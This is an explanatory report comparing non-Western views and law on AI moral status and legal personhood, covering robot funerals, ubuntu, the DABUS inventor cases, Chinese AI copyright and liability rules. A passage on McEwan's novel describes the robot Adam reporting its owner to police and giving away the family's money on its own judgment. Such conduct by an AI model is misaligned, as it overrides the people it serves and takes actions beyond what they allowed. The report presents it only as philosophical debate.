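
In *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, White and Katsuno (2021) describe a 2018 service for 109 AIBO robot dogs. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits and release them from their bodies. He also read a prayer he had written, in which he said that there is no difference between inanimate and animate objects. Afterwards, employees of the repair company packed up the robots to use their parts in other AIBOs. They called the dismantled dogs "organ donors".

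This was a Buddhist service, although writers often cite such rituals as evidence about Shinto. Ōi told White and Katsuno that AIBO had helped him understand the teaching that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have Buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. The teaching includes things that cannot suffer. But if everything has Buddha-nature, a robot has no better claim to rights than a river or a blade of grass, and people have to use some of these things to live.

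The participants' beliefs were also less definite than the ceremony might suggest. White and Katsuno report that Ōi understood AIBO as a simulation of life but still treated it as more than that. A media consultant told them he believed his possessions had spirits simply because he wanted to believe it.

A family could hold a farewell service for a robot and then donate it for parts. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, found that this made parting easier. The service shows respect for the robot, but it also prepares people to let the robot be dismantled, which is close to the opposite of recognizing a right to continued existence.

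Kureha also worries that if people are encouraged to treat robots as alive, manufacturers could exploit their affection by claiming that a robot has expensive needs. For example, a manufacturer might tell a family that their old companion will "die" unless they pay for a new subscription.

### Ubuntu and belonging to a community

*Ubuntu* is a southern African word often translated as "humanness". Philosophers connect it with the saying "a person is a person through other persons". Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) notes that scholars of AI ethics often present ubuntu as an alternative to individualism.

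Many African philosophers regard personhood as something people achieve by living well with others. In *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, Wareham (2021) gives the example of Kenneth Kaunda, the president of Zambia, who confused his guests when he said, as high praise, that Margaret Thatcher was "truly a person".

In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) argue that a robot could be a person. They hold that a being is a person if it can commune with others and has social virtues such as kindness and loyalty, even if it is not sentient. They point out that in some African traditions people have duties to their ancestors as long as the ancestors remain connected to the community. Nancy Jecker is an American bioethicist, and Caesar Atuire and Martin Odei Ajei are philosophers at the University of Ghana, so the article is written partly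 from within African philosophy.

Jecker and colleagues illustrate the argument with robots from two novels, concluding that Klara is a person and Adam is not. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a devoted companion to a sick girl and becomes close to her family. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is conscious and brilliant but reports one of its owners to the police for lying in court and gives away the money the couple depend on.

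The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon objects that Adam did the right thing, because lying under oath is wrong. In *Two Steps Forward* (2022), Jecker and colleagues reply that the woman lied to convict the man who had raped her friend, and that Adam betrayed its family without giving them a chance to discuss what to do. This explains why Adam was a bad companion, but it is less clear why a bad companion should have a lower moral status. Humans who betray their families can still be wronged, and a conscious robot could presumably suffer however it behaved.

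Jecker and colleagues partly accept this. Adam's owner destroys it with a hammer, and they think this was wrong even though Adam was not a person. They hold that any being with a place in a community deserves some respect. In their view, people may reprogram, restrain or even destroy a dangerous robot, but there is a strong presumption against doing so brutally. They also want human communities to have the final say about a robot's status. That is sensible if the robot is dangerous, but it gives little protection to a robot that people have unfairly rejected.

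Wareham, of Utrecht University, avoids some of these problems by separating two meanings of "person", the ideal that Kaunda had in mind and a threshold for full moral status, including rights. Wareham holds that people who fall short of the ideal keep their rights, and knows of nobody who has proposed otherwise. Jecker and colleagues, by contrast, read many African accounts as allowing that human beings who fail to become persons may lack full moral status, although they think such people are still owed moral concern. If Wareham is right, Klara's kindness would make it admirable but would not by itself give it rights.

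Wareham takes the threshold from Thaddeus Metz, an American-born philosopher who works in South Africa. Metz argues that the highest moral status depends on the capacity for harmonious relationships, which means being able both to care about others and to be cared about by them. Wareham argues that an AI could in principle qualify, even though the account seems to favour humans by focusing on relationships with normal human beings.

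Others would restrict personhood to humans. Wareham discusses Godfrey Tangwa's view that infants and people with severe mental disabilities deserve no less moral consideration than other people, which suggests that being human is enough for full moral status. Wareham reports that Oyowe criticizes a stricter view, that being human is also necessary. Wareham finds this stricter view arbitrary unless somebody can explain what is special about humans. Infants are protected if being human is enough, so defenders of the stricter view need a separate reason to exclude machines.

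The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu supplied one possible reason when he argued that a human being can answer a call for help but gold and fine clothes cannot. Jecker and colleagues reply that Klara can answer too. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives another reason, that people become more human through relationships with other human beings, so robots shouldn't replace those relationships. This is a good reason not to leave the grandfather alone with a robot all day, but it does not show that the robot has no moral status, since a family can care about a dog without using it to replace human company.

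Segun, writing from Cape Town, argues in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* that companies' motives for adopting AI may conflict with African values of community and dignity. Jecker and colleagues also worry about companies that design robots for profit, but think people can design them to strengthen communities instead.

The family's robot has its best chance of counting as a person on Jecker and colleagues' view, because it has been part of a household for ten years. On their view, if it has been kind and loyal, it would be wrong to throw it out like a broken appliance. But it might not be entitled to stay. Jecker and colleagues describe the robot Klara, who ends up in a junkyard in Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, as having served its purpose, and they don't condemn the family. They would also save a human before a robot, other things being equal,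 even if the robot were better at relationships than any human.

### Rights for an AI's own sake

Some scholars outside the West argue that AI could matter morally for its own sake. Atuire and Ajei are the clearest examples. They think a robot like Klara would be a person, a status they associate with a right to life, but they don't say that any existing robot is like Klara. Wareham, writing from a European university, reaches a similar conclusion about possible future AI but deliberately leaves open whether moral persons should also be legal persons.

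Chinese philosophers are also discussing the question. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings both in theories based on intrinsic properties, such as sentience, and in theories based on relationships. Their approach starts from the continuity of relationships. Continuity would presumably distinguish the family's robot from a new one, but it would not establish that either had experiences.

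Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wants humans and advanced AI to live together in a "symbiotic society". *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that humans and AI shape the AI's values together instead of humans imposing theirs. Humans would oversee the AI and make the final decisions. The AI would also develop self-awareness and empathy, so that it cared about human well-being without being told to.

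Zeng and colleagues' proposal is mainly a way to make very capable AI safe. An AI could help shape a society's values without having a right to own property or to keep running. But if engineers gave an AI real self-awareness and empathy to make it safer, they would also strengthen the case that it had interests of its own. Humans might still be justified in keeping the final decision, but they could no longer defend this by saying the AI was only a tool.

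## Can an AI be an inventor or author outside the West?

A patent application normally has to name an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American AI engineer, has named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in applications covering 18 jurisdictions, so courts and patent offices have had to decide whether a machine can legally be an inventor. South Africa accepted DABUS as an inventor, while Japan, South Korea, China, India and Saudi Arabia refused. Chinese courts have faced a similar problem in copyright and have dealt with it by looking for a human author.

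### Why the inventor's name matters

Patent law usually gives the right to a patent to the inventor first, so an applicant who is not the inventor must have obtained the right from the inventor. Most inventors work for companies, which acquire the right through an employment contract or a statute. An AI system that cannot own anything has no right to pass on, so naming one as the inventor raises the question of its legal status.

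But being an inventor involves much less than being a legal person. An inventor doesn't have to own the patent, sign contracts or pay damages. The Artificial Inventor Project, which presents Thaler's side of the litigation, accepts that DABUS has no rights. It argues that Thaler should own the patents because he owns DABUS, much as a farmer owns the calves born to the farm's cows. It wants DABUS named as the inventor because a person who claimed the machine's inventions would be taking credit for work they had not done.

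Legal personality is also not enough to make something an inventor, since most patent offices will not list a company as one even though companies are legal persons. China's patent guidelines, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025), exclude research groups as well as AI systems. A legislature could therefore decide whether an AI can be an inventor separately from whether it is a legal person. In 2021, an Australian judge held that DABUS could be an inventor without being a legal person, even though it could not own the patent, but an appeal court reversed the decision the next year.

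### South Africa's patent

In July 2021 South Africa issued the world's first patent to list an AI as the inventor, according to Managing IP's *DABUS*. The application combined two inventions: a food container with a bumpy wall that lets several containers lock together, and a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention.

South Africa does not examine whether an invention is new or inventive before granting a patent. Thaler's supporters point out that its patent office does check formalities, including the inventor's name. But accepting a form is much weaker evidence of what the law allows than a reasoned decision would be. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship* (2026), a survey by the United Nations agency for intellectual property, records the grant but no court ruling that tests it. The patent belongs to Thaler rather than to DABUS.

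### Japan and South Korea

The Japan Patent Office told Thaler to name a human inventor instead of DABUS and dismissed the application when he refused. The Tokyo District Court upheld the dismissal on 16 May 2024. *DABUS Case in Japan* (Suzuki, 2025) sets out the provisions the court relied on. The Intellectual Property Basic Act lists inventions among the products of "human creative activity". Article 36 of the Patent Act requires the "name" of the inventor but the "name or corporate name" of the applicant, which implies that only the applicant can be a company. Article 29 lets the "person" who made an invention obtain a patent, and the court reasoned that an AI cannot be that person because it is not a legal person.

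The court also saw practical problems with inventions made by AI. Patent offices decide whether an invention is obvious by considering how it would look to a person skilled in the field. *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) reports that the court found it hard to say who that person would be if the inventor were a machine, or how long the patent should last. The court said that a democratic process should settle how to treat such inventions, and urged lawmakers to decide as soon as possible because they are important to industry.

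The Intellectual Property High Court dismissed Thaler's appeal in January 2025. It held that the right to obtain a patent arises only when a human being makes an invention, and that the Patent Act has no procedure for granting a patent on any other basis. Thaler had also relied on the Civil Code's rules on "fruits", under which the owner of a thing owns what it produces. According to Yabe, the court answered that DABUS was not a tangible thing that Thaler could possess and own. This court, too, asked lawmakers to discuss the issue carefully. The Japanese software information centre SOFTIC reported that the Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal on 4 March 2026, which made the ruling final.

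The Japanese government has taken up the courts' invitation. In May 2024 an expert group under the Cabinet Office said it had not confirmed any case of AI creating things without human involvement. It recommended treating the humans who contributed creatively to the essential part of an invention as its inventors. But it thought the government should keep studying whether an AI could itself hold the right to obtain a patent, which would be a small part of legal personality. The government's 2025 intellectual property programme does not rule out AI inventors either. According to Yabe, it discusses whether an AI could qualify by setting the problem, choosing a solution and judging how well it works. The government asked a patent committee for conclusions, and the committee planned to examine what would happen if the law recognized AI inventors.

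South Korean courts reached the same result with more argument about policy. The Seoul Administrative Court ruled against Thaler in June 2023. The Seoul lawyer Syhoon Kim (2024) explains in *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be an Inventor?* that the court relied mainly on Article 33 of the Patent Act, which says who may obtain a patent. It also relied on the Act's definition of an invention as the creation of a "technical idea", which it thought only a human mind could have. An inventor also needs the capacity to hold rights, which the Civil Act gives only to human beings and juridical persons. The court classed AI as a tangible thing made of software and hardware. The Japanese court later said that DABUS was not a tangible thing, though it agreed that an AI could not be an inventor.

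The Seoul court worried that recognizing AI inventors could weaken human intelligence and let a few large companies with powerful AI dominate the patent system. The second worry is reasonable, but the ruling does little to address it, because a large company can still use AI to produce thousands of inventions and name its employees as the inventors if they contributed enough. The court also found no evidence of "strong" AI that could act without algorithms or data from humans. This seems a demanding test, since few human inventors could manage without knowledge from other people.

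The Seoul High Court upheld the ruling on 16 May 2024, the same day as the Tokyo judgment. It said that stretching the word "inventor" to include AI would go beyond legitimate interpretation, and that whether to protect AI's inventions should be decided through public discussion and legislation. Thaler appealed to the Supreme Court of Korea in June 2024. The Artificial Inventor Project listed the appeal as pending in March 2026, and WIPO's survey that August recorded no decision.

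### China, India and Saudi Arabia

China's patent office rejected the DABUS application, and its review panel upheld the rejection in January 2024. The panel held that an inventor must be both a civil subject and a natural person. The first requirement is enough to exclude AI, and the second also excludes companies. In WIPO's summary of the decision, the panel does not call on lawmakers to act. Thaler sued in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, where the case was still pending in September 2026, according to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*.

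The Chinese guidelines already barred applicants from naming an AI as an inventor, and a revision in force since January 2026 adds that an inventor must be a natural person. But examiners generally do not check whether the person named made the invention unless there is evidence that they did not. Thaler's applications failed because he disclosed that a machine had made the inventions, and an applicant who put their own name on a machine's invention instead would probably not be caught.

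India's patent office refused the application on 15 April 2026. A European Commission help desk for businesses says the refusal has been described as India's first substantive ruling on AI inventors. *The Thaler Decision in India and the Crisis of Anthropocentric Patent Theory* (Borthakur, 2026) explains the reasoning. Section 6 of the Patents Act lets three kinds of people apply: the "true and first inventor", someone to whom the inventor has assigned the right, and the legal representative of an inventor who has died. The official concluded that the Act assumes an inventor who can assign a right and leave an estate, and an AI can do neither. Section 7, on proving the right to apply, and Section 10, on declaring who the inventor is, supported the same reading.

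Thaler pointed out that the Act defines "person" to include the government, which is not human. The official replied that the government, unlike DABUS, can own property, assign rights and go to court. Thaler's agent had told the hearing that DABUS could sign a document proving Thaler's right to apply, if the office needed one. But its signature would have been useless because, as Thaler's supporters accept, DABUS had no right to transfer.

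The official added that artificial persons exist only because the law recognizes them, and that no Indian statute recognizes AI. This is correct, but India's courts recognized idols as juristic persons without a statute, so a court might have more room than a patent official to adopt Ganguli's proposal to do the same for AI. Thaler also cited a 2021 parliamentary committee report that recommended a separate category of rights for AI and AI-related inventions. The official accepted that the report raised real policy concerns but said that only Parliament could change the law.

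India's patent office would have refused the container application even if it had named a human inventor, because the office also found that Thaler had not answered its objection that the design lacked an inventive step. Neither Borthakur nor WIPO's later survey mentions an appeal.

Saudi Arabia refused the application on 1 January 2024, after initially accepting its formalities. Saudi rules require the inventor's name to match an official identity document and to consist of a first name, father's name, grandfather's name and family name. The authority also noted that AI lacks legal capacity. WIPO's account of the decision does not mention the robot Sophia's supposed citizenship.

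Western courts have mostly agreed that an inventor must be human. WIPO reports that the highest courts to rule on DABUS in the United Kingdom and Germany reached this conclusion, as did a US federal appeals court, although the German court accepts as inventor a person who substantially influenced the AI's result. US courts also refused copyright in a work that Thaler attributed to AI software, and Holland & Knight (2026) reported in March that the Supreme Court had declined to hear his appeal.

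### Who wrote the stock market report?

Chinese copyright law is more flexible about authors than patent law is about inventors. A company can count as the author of a work if it directed the work's creation and takes responsibility for it. An author therefore need not be human but must be a civil subject.

This rule decided the Dreamwriter case. In August 2018 the technology company Tencent published a stock market report that its Dreamwriter software had written, and another company copied the report onto its own website. Tencent sued in Shenzhen. In December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court held that the report was a protected work and that Tencent was its author.

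The software wrote the report in about two minutes, with nobody involved. The court said that looking only at those two minutes would in a sense treat the software as the creator, which it thought was wrong. It looked instead at what Tencent's staff had done beforehand, such as choosing the data, the templates and the conditions that would trigger the software. It found enough human choice in that work to make the report original, and awarded Tencent 1,500 yuan.

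In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court extended copyright protection to an individual user in 2023. Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator, and Liu used it without permission to illustrate an article. The court held that the model could not be an author because it was not a legal subject. It made Li the copyright owner because of Li's work in designing the prompts and selecting the final image (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). Courts in Changshu and Wuhan followed similar reasoning for users who had repeatedly revised their prompts, adjusted the settings and chosen among the results.

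*Li v. Liu* gives users more credit than Dreamwriter gave Tencent's staff. Tencent's templates fixed much of the report's structure in advance. Someone who types a prompt into an image generator leaves the position of every line to the model, and may not know what the picture will look like until it appears. In that respect, the user is more like a client who commissions a painting than like the painter. The court answered that the user's later revisions and choices shaped the result. That reasoning is more convincing for a user who spends hours revising a picture than for one who keeps the first attempt.

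Chinese courts became stricter in 2025. In April, a court in Zhangjiagang required a claimant to show their own aesthetic choices through complete records of how they had made an image, and an appeal court in Suzhou upheld the ruling. Li and colleagues note that a claim is also weaker if the same prompts do not reproduce the image. In September, the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim because the records were incomplete. In November, Li and colleagues report, a Shanghai court held that a loose list of prompts was only a set of ideas, which copyright does not protect.

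Testing whether the image can be reproduced makes some sense as a measure of control. If the same prompt gives a different picture every time, the prompt did not determine what was in it. But copyright protects street photographs, even though a photographer could not take the same picture of a busy street twice.

The later courts disagreed with the earlier ones about how much a human had to contribute and how to prove it. None of the courts treated the AI as a possible author. When a claim fails, the picture has no copyright owner.

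China's Supreme People's Court has not decided whether AI-generated content can have copyright. Its five-year plan for intellectual property, published in April 2026, lists the legal nature of such content among the subjects on which courts need rules, according to the National Law Review. But MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reported that the court's September opinion on AI disputes left the question open.

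### Has anyone accepted an AI as a legal subject?

None of these decisions accepts an AI as a legal subject. South Africa named a machine as the inventor on a patent but gave the rights to the machine's owner. Elsewhere, courts and officials assumed that the machine had no legal personality and decided what that meant for patents or copyright. They did not have to consider whether the law should give AI legal personality, because Thaler never asked for it.

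Borthakur thinks patent offices and courts have avoided the hard questions about AI and innovation by treating the dispute as a narrow matter of interpreting statutes. This description is fair, but it is a weak criticism of the decisions, because a patent official has no authority to create a new kind of legal person. Borthakur accepts that the Indian decision was legally correct. The courts in Tokyo and Seoul said openly that a question remained and that lawmakers should answer it.

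Looking for a human contributor is a more effective way to avoid the question, and it usually works. Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a drug with fewer side effects, rejects its first 40 suggestions and changes the 41st. The chemist can be the inventor, and nobody has to discuss the software's status. If the chemist only pressed a button, Japanese law would probably recognize no inventor, and the chemist's company could not get a patent. The company would then have a reason to exaggerate the chemist's role or keep the drug's origin secret.

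A legislature could close this gap without giving AI any status. India has already done something similar in copyright, where its Copyright Act defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the work to be created". A matching rule for patents could give Thaler the patent he wants, although he would have to accept being named as the inventor.

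## What explains the differences from Europe and the United States?

None of the jurisdictions in the table below has made AI a legal person. They differ in who could change that, the reasons courts and lawmakers give for refusing, and who pays when an AI system causes harm.

| Jurisdiction | AI's present status | Who decides it | Main reason given against personality | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
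| Russia | Legal object | Parliament, by amending the Civil Code | AI has no property or will of its own | Civil Code rules; strict if a court finds a source of increased danger |
| China | Not a civil subject | The national legislature; courts apply its list | AI is not on the Civil Code's list | Fault for chatbots; product liability for physical machines |
| Japan | Not a legal person | Parliament | Existing law gives rights only to humans and juridical persons | Fault for software alone; strict for defective goods, including built-in software |
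| South Korea | Not a legal person | Parliament | The Civil Act gives rights only to humans and juridical persons | Fault in general; strict for defective goods |
| India | Not a legal person | Parliament, and perhaps the courts | No statute recognizes AI, and it cannot own or assign anything | Existing general law; a government committee recommends "graded" liability |
| European Union | Legal object | EU and national lawmakers | Someone who built or used the system can nearly always answer for the harm | Strict for defective products, including software under the new directive; otherwise mostly national fault rules |
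| United States | Legal object; Idaho and Utah forbid personhood | State legislatures and courts | Owners could blame the machine; only humans bear God's image | State negligence and product liability law |

Legal history, political order, economic interest and culture could each explain part of this pattern. A complete explanation would have to cover both the agreement about status and the disagreement about liability.

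### Borrowed codes

Russia, China, Japan and South Korea took much of their civil law from Europe, especially Germany. Japan wanted a modern code partly to persuade Western powers to give up their unequal treaties. A French adviser, Gustave Boissonade, wrote much of the first version, but the code Japan adopted in the 1890s relied heavily on drafts of the German Civil Code. Japan applied this code in colonial Korea, and South Korea kept much of the structure in its own 1958 code.

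Japanese advisers also helped draft a code for China in the last years of the empire. The Republic of China's code of 1929–1931 drew on German, Swiss and Japanese law. The Communists abolished it on the mainland in 1949, but Chinese lawyers returned to many of the same concepts when they rebuilt civil law starting in the 1980s. Russian jurists had studied German law closely before the revolution, and German concepts survived in the Soviet codes and Russia's present Civil Code.

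The German code first covers natural and juridical persons, then things, which it defines as physical objects. Japan's code defines things in nearly the same way. A judge who starts from such a code can reject an AI as a legal subject without asking what it can do, because the AI is neither a human being nor an organization. The Hangzhou Internet Court did this in the case of the invented campus, and the Seoul courts used similar reasoning about DABUS.

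Shared codes therefore correctly predict that Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and most of the European Union treat AI as an object. But American and Indian lawyers reached the same result without a German-style code. In any legal system, a new kind of machine starts out as an object and stays one unless somebody with authority changes its status.

The codes better explain who has the authority to recognize new legal persons. Judges in common-law countries have more freedom to do so than Chinese or Russian judges, which helps to explain the bans on AI personhood in Utah and Idaho. Indian judges have used this freedom for animals as well as idols. Atabekov's *Legal Analysis of the Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* describes *Karnail Singh v. State of Haryana*, in which a High Court treated animals as legal entities in the care of citizens, much as children are in the care of their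 parents.

But courts in countries with civil codes can still make such rulings. In Argentina, a judge accepted that an orangutan called Sandra was a "non-human person" with rights. In Colombia, a court used the example of companies to support a similar claim for a bear called Chucho, but the Constitutional Court overturned the decision.

Shared origins also explain little about liability. Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 followed the European directive of 1985 in making manufacturers strictly liable for defective goods. The European Union has since extended the rule to software, but Japan has not.

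### Political order

Governments that control technology closely and promote official values may be more likely to keep treating AI as property, while countries with strong individual rights may be more likely to extend rights to machines through the courts. Some evidence supports this. Russia's new law makes state support for AI models depend partly on traditional Russian values, and Chinese scholars on all sides assume that AI should serve human beings. In the United States, an animal rights group has challenged Utah's ban in court.

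But American legislators promote official values too. The sponsor of Ohio's bill appealed to the doctrine that humans are made in God's image, which excludes machines at least as firmly as anything in the Russian law. Political control has not stopped Russian and Chinese scholars from publishing some of the most detailed proposals for making AI a legal person. Japan, South Korea and India, all democracies with active courts, take the same position on AI's status as Russia and China.

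Constitutional litigation has not clearly favoured nonhumans in the West either. New York judges refused to recognize chimpanzees as persons, while judges in the Indian and Argentine cases were more receptive to claims on behalf of nonhumans.

How a country divides power seems to matter more than its official values. Cornelius (2025), in *A Comparative Perspective on the Future of Law in a Time of Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the European Union's single AI Act with the American mixture of federal measures, executive orders and state laws. According to the act's preamble, different national rules could break up the EU's internal market, and Cornelius concludes that protecting this market is the act's main purpose, despite its many references to safety and rights. The United States has no comparable general statute, so Idaho and Utah could each settle the question of personhood themselves.

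China and Russia are more centralized than Europe and the United States. The Supreme People's Court gave guidance to every Chinese court in one document, and the Russian parliament can change the status of AI nationwide by amending one code. Centralization helps predict how quickly a country could change its law, but not what it would decide. Russia could create an electronic person faster than fifty American states could, but its parliament has shown no wish to.

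Politics may have more influence on arguments that AI deserves rights for its own sake. Such arguments are awkward in China, where official policy emphasizes keeping AI under human control. Yet Yi Zeng's proposal for a "symbiotic society" of humans and AI came from a state research academy in Beijing, so China's limits on such arguments are not very strict.

### Who gains if companies don't have to pay?

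Sukhanov suspects that developers support legal personality for AI because they want blame to fall on the machine. If he is right, governments competing for AI investment should find the idea tempting, and Japan and the United States are both competing. Japan's AI Basic Plan of 2025 warns the country "cannot afford to fall behind", according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and emphasizes removing regulations that might get in the way, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*.

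Yet none of these governments has created an electronic person, probably because there are simpler ways to protect companies. Suppose a program makes a mistake that costs a shop 10 million yen. Under a fault rule, a developer who took reasonable care owes the shop nothing. If the program were a legal person with a compensation fund, somebody would have had to pay into the fund before anything went wrong. The fault rule is therefore cheaper for a careful developer than owning such a program.

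Industrial policy explains the liability rules better than it explains AI's legal status. The Hangzhou court said that strict liability for chatbots could hold back innovation. In 2025, the European Commission, also worried about competitiveness, withdrew its proposal to make fault-based claims easier.

Industry influence does not easily explain every rule. The European Union made developers strictly liable for defective software in 2024. In Russia, the government proposed a fault rule that would have suited developers, but parliament dropped it after experts on civil law objected. Companies also have opposing interests. A hospital that buys diagnostic software gains if the developer is strictly liable for its defects, and a bank may prefer a rule that excuses it for relying on a system it had good reason to trust.

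Because American executive orders on AI suit technology companies so well, Cornelius infers that "technology billionaires" influenced them. But state legislatures and courts make most of the rules on compensation, and they do not always favour these companies. Ohio's bill, which an industry group opposed, would make developers liable for defects. Federal policies also do not simply follow public opinion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey in which 41 percent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 percent thought it would go too far.

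### Are East Asians friendlier to machines?

Many writers expect Shinto, Buddhist or Confucian ideas to make people in East Asia more accepting of machines. The evidence is mixed, partly because "openness" to machines can mean several things, although *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) states that studies "consistently" find greater openness to social robots in Japan, Korea and China.

The largest direct comparison concerns cruelty to robots. In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants rated 13 short descriptions of people mistreating robots, such as someone repeatedly shooting at one in the woods with a pellet gun, from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Japanese participants objected more, by about half a standard deviation.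 If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65 percent of the time.

Ikari and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are superior to everything else, on which Americans scored higher. Animism does not obviously explain the gap, since the two groups scored about the same on questions about treating objects as if they were alive or had minds. However, the researchers left out a set of questions about divinity in nature because it was too closely tied to Shinto, so they may have missed a specifically Shinto influence. Some participants may also have objected to the pellet gun because the robot belonged to somebody.

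*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people recruited in Japan and 604 Americans from an earlier experiment played games for money. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player could then share, giving each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Some participants played with a human and others with an AI. Among Americans in the second role, 75 percent shared with a human who had trusted them, but only 34 percent shared with an AI. In Japan, the figures were 66 and 56 percent.

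The Japanese gap was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest preference for humans. Japanese players who took advantage of an AI also felt guiltier than Americans who did, averaging 2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. The Japanese sessions took place in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, so the results might differ today.

Newer evidence on chatbots shows a similar pattern. Setionago (2025) reports in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* that Folk, Wu and Heine surveyed 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese and Japanese participants had more positive attitudes than Americans to conversations between humans and chatbots. They also attributed human qualities to technology more than Americans did, with the Chinese scoring highest. Participants only imagined the conversations, so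 they may behave differently with a real chatbot.

However, Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies that suggests people in Japan and Korea see robots *less* positively than people in several Western countries, perhaps because they have more experience of what robots can't do. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation reports that Japanese people, like people in some Western countries, are pessimistic about AI in several respects. These findings are compatible with the survey on cruelty, because someone can expect AI to be bad for society and still think it is wrong to shoot a robot.

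People in different countries differ less in how they assign blame. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany about a pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers. For some participants the pilot was a human, and for others it was an AI. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the pilot was "morally responsible". In all three countries, people blamed the AI less than the human pilot, but they blamed the general who sent the pilot more when the pilot was an AI. The AI's average rating was above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found similar judgments of robots in Japan and the United States.

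Beliefs about consciousness don't divide neatly between East and West either. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organization, asked 1,023 people from more than 70 countries whether an AI had ever seemed to understand their emotions or be conscious, and 36.3 percent said it had. Agnew, its research director, reports that the sharpest contrast was between Arabic-speaking regions, where people rejected the idea, and southern Europe, where they were more open to it. These regional comparisons are rough because the survey averaged only about 15 people per country. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* summarizes the result as one in three people believing their AI might be conscious. That is a stronger claim, since a person can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking it is conscious.

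Few surveys ask people in several countries about legal rights for robots. Older ones generally found that only minorities in the United States, Japan, China and Thailand wanted robots to have any. Answers also depend on how people understand the question. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) asked online users about 11 possible rights and found that respondents became more favourable after the researchers corrected misconceptions about legal personhood. The phrasing of the questions also affected the answers, which is a particular problem for surveys in more than one language.

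Public attitudes toward AI do not closely match the law. Japanese people seem more troubled than Americans by cruelty to robots, but robots are property in both countries. Americans and Germans assign some moral responsibility to an AI pilot, while their laws assign it none. Culture has had more effect on ceremonies and on the reasons people give. Shibuya's officials presumably expected residents to enjoy a certificate for a chatbot, and the argument that humans are made in God's image is more useful in Ohio than it would be in Tokyo. Neither the certificate nor the religious argument determines who would be liable if the chatbot gave harmful advice.

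### Reading the same texts

Part of the agreement about status may come from lawyers in different countries reading the same authors. Musina's *Theoretical Aspects of Identifying Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in a Russian law journal, draws on Solum's 1992 article and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution. Like Chesterman, Musina distinguishes instrumental reasons for personality from inherent ones. Musina thinks states should give AI systems rights and duties.

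Atabekov, who works at the same Moscow university, also starts from Western examples. He credits Solum with proposing a legal structure for AI based on trusts, although Solum mainly asked whether an AI could be a trustee. Atabekov considers treating AI like an animal, a human or an artificial person, and prefers the last because it would require the fewest changes to the law. Guo in China and Choi in South Korea also refer to the European resolution, which has arguably been discussed for longer abroad than in the European Parliament.

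These scholars also make arguments of their own. Atabekov reports that Gabov and Khavanova think legal personality for AI is premature, while Gadzhiev is open to a status based on that of companies. The Russian dispute about whether a legal subject needs property or a will also has its own history and authorities, but it is connected to debates elsewhere. Gabov, Gadzhiev and Sukhanov all sit on the editorial board of the Moscow journal that published Cornelius, a South African, on European and American law. The board also includes professors from Germany, Britain, the United States, India and China.

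The agreement in the table is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the lawyers in the seven groups have read the same proposal and the same replies, and may share the same oversights. If the groups had rejected AI personality independently, their agreement would be a good reason to think the objections were sound.

Ideas from outside Europe and the United States seem to spread less easily. Atabekov calls India's approach to animals "exotic", and Musina cites an English case to show that Indian temples can be legal persons.

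## What have states agreed together about the status of AI?

Nearly every state has accepted a non-binding document that opposes legal personality for AI. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) advises governments to make sure that a human being, or a legal person such as a company, is ultimately responsible for what AI does. It adds that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Most other international texts on AI deal with human control of AI rather than its legal status.

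### UNESCO's advice

The General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. UNESCO then had 193 member states, including Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

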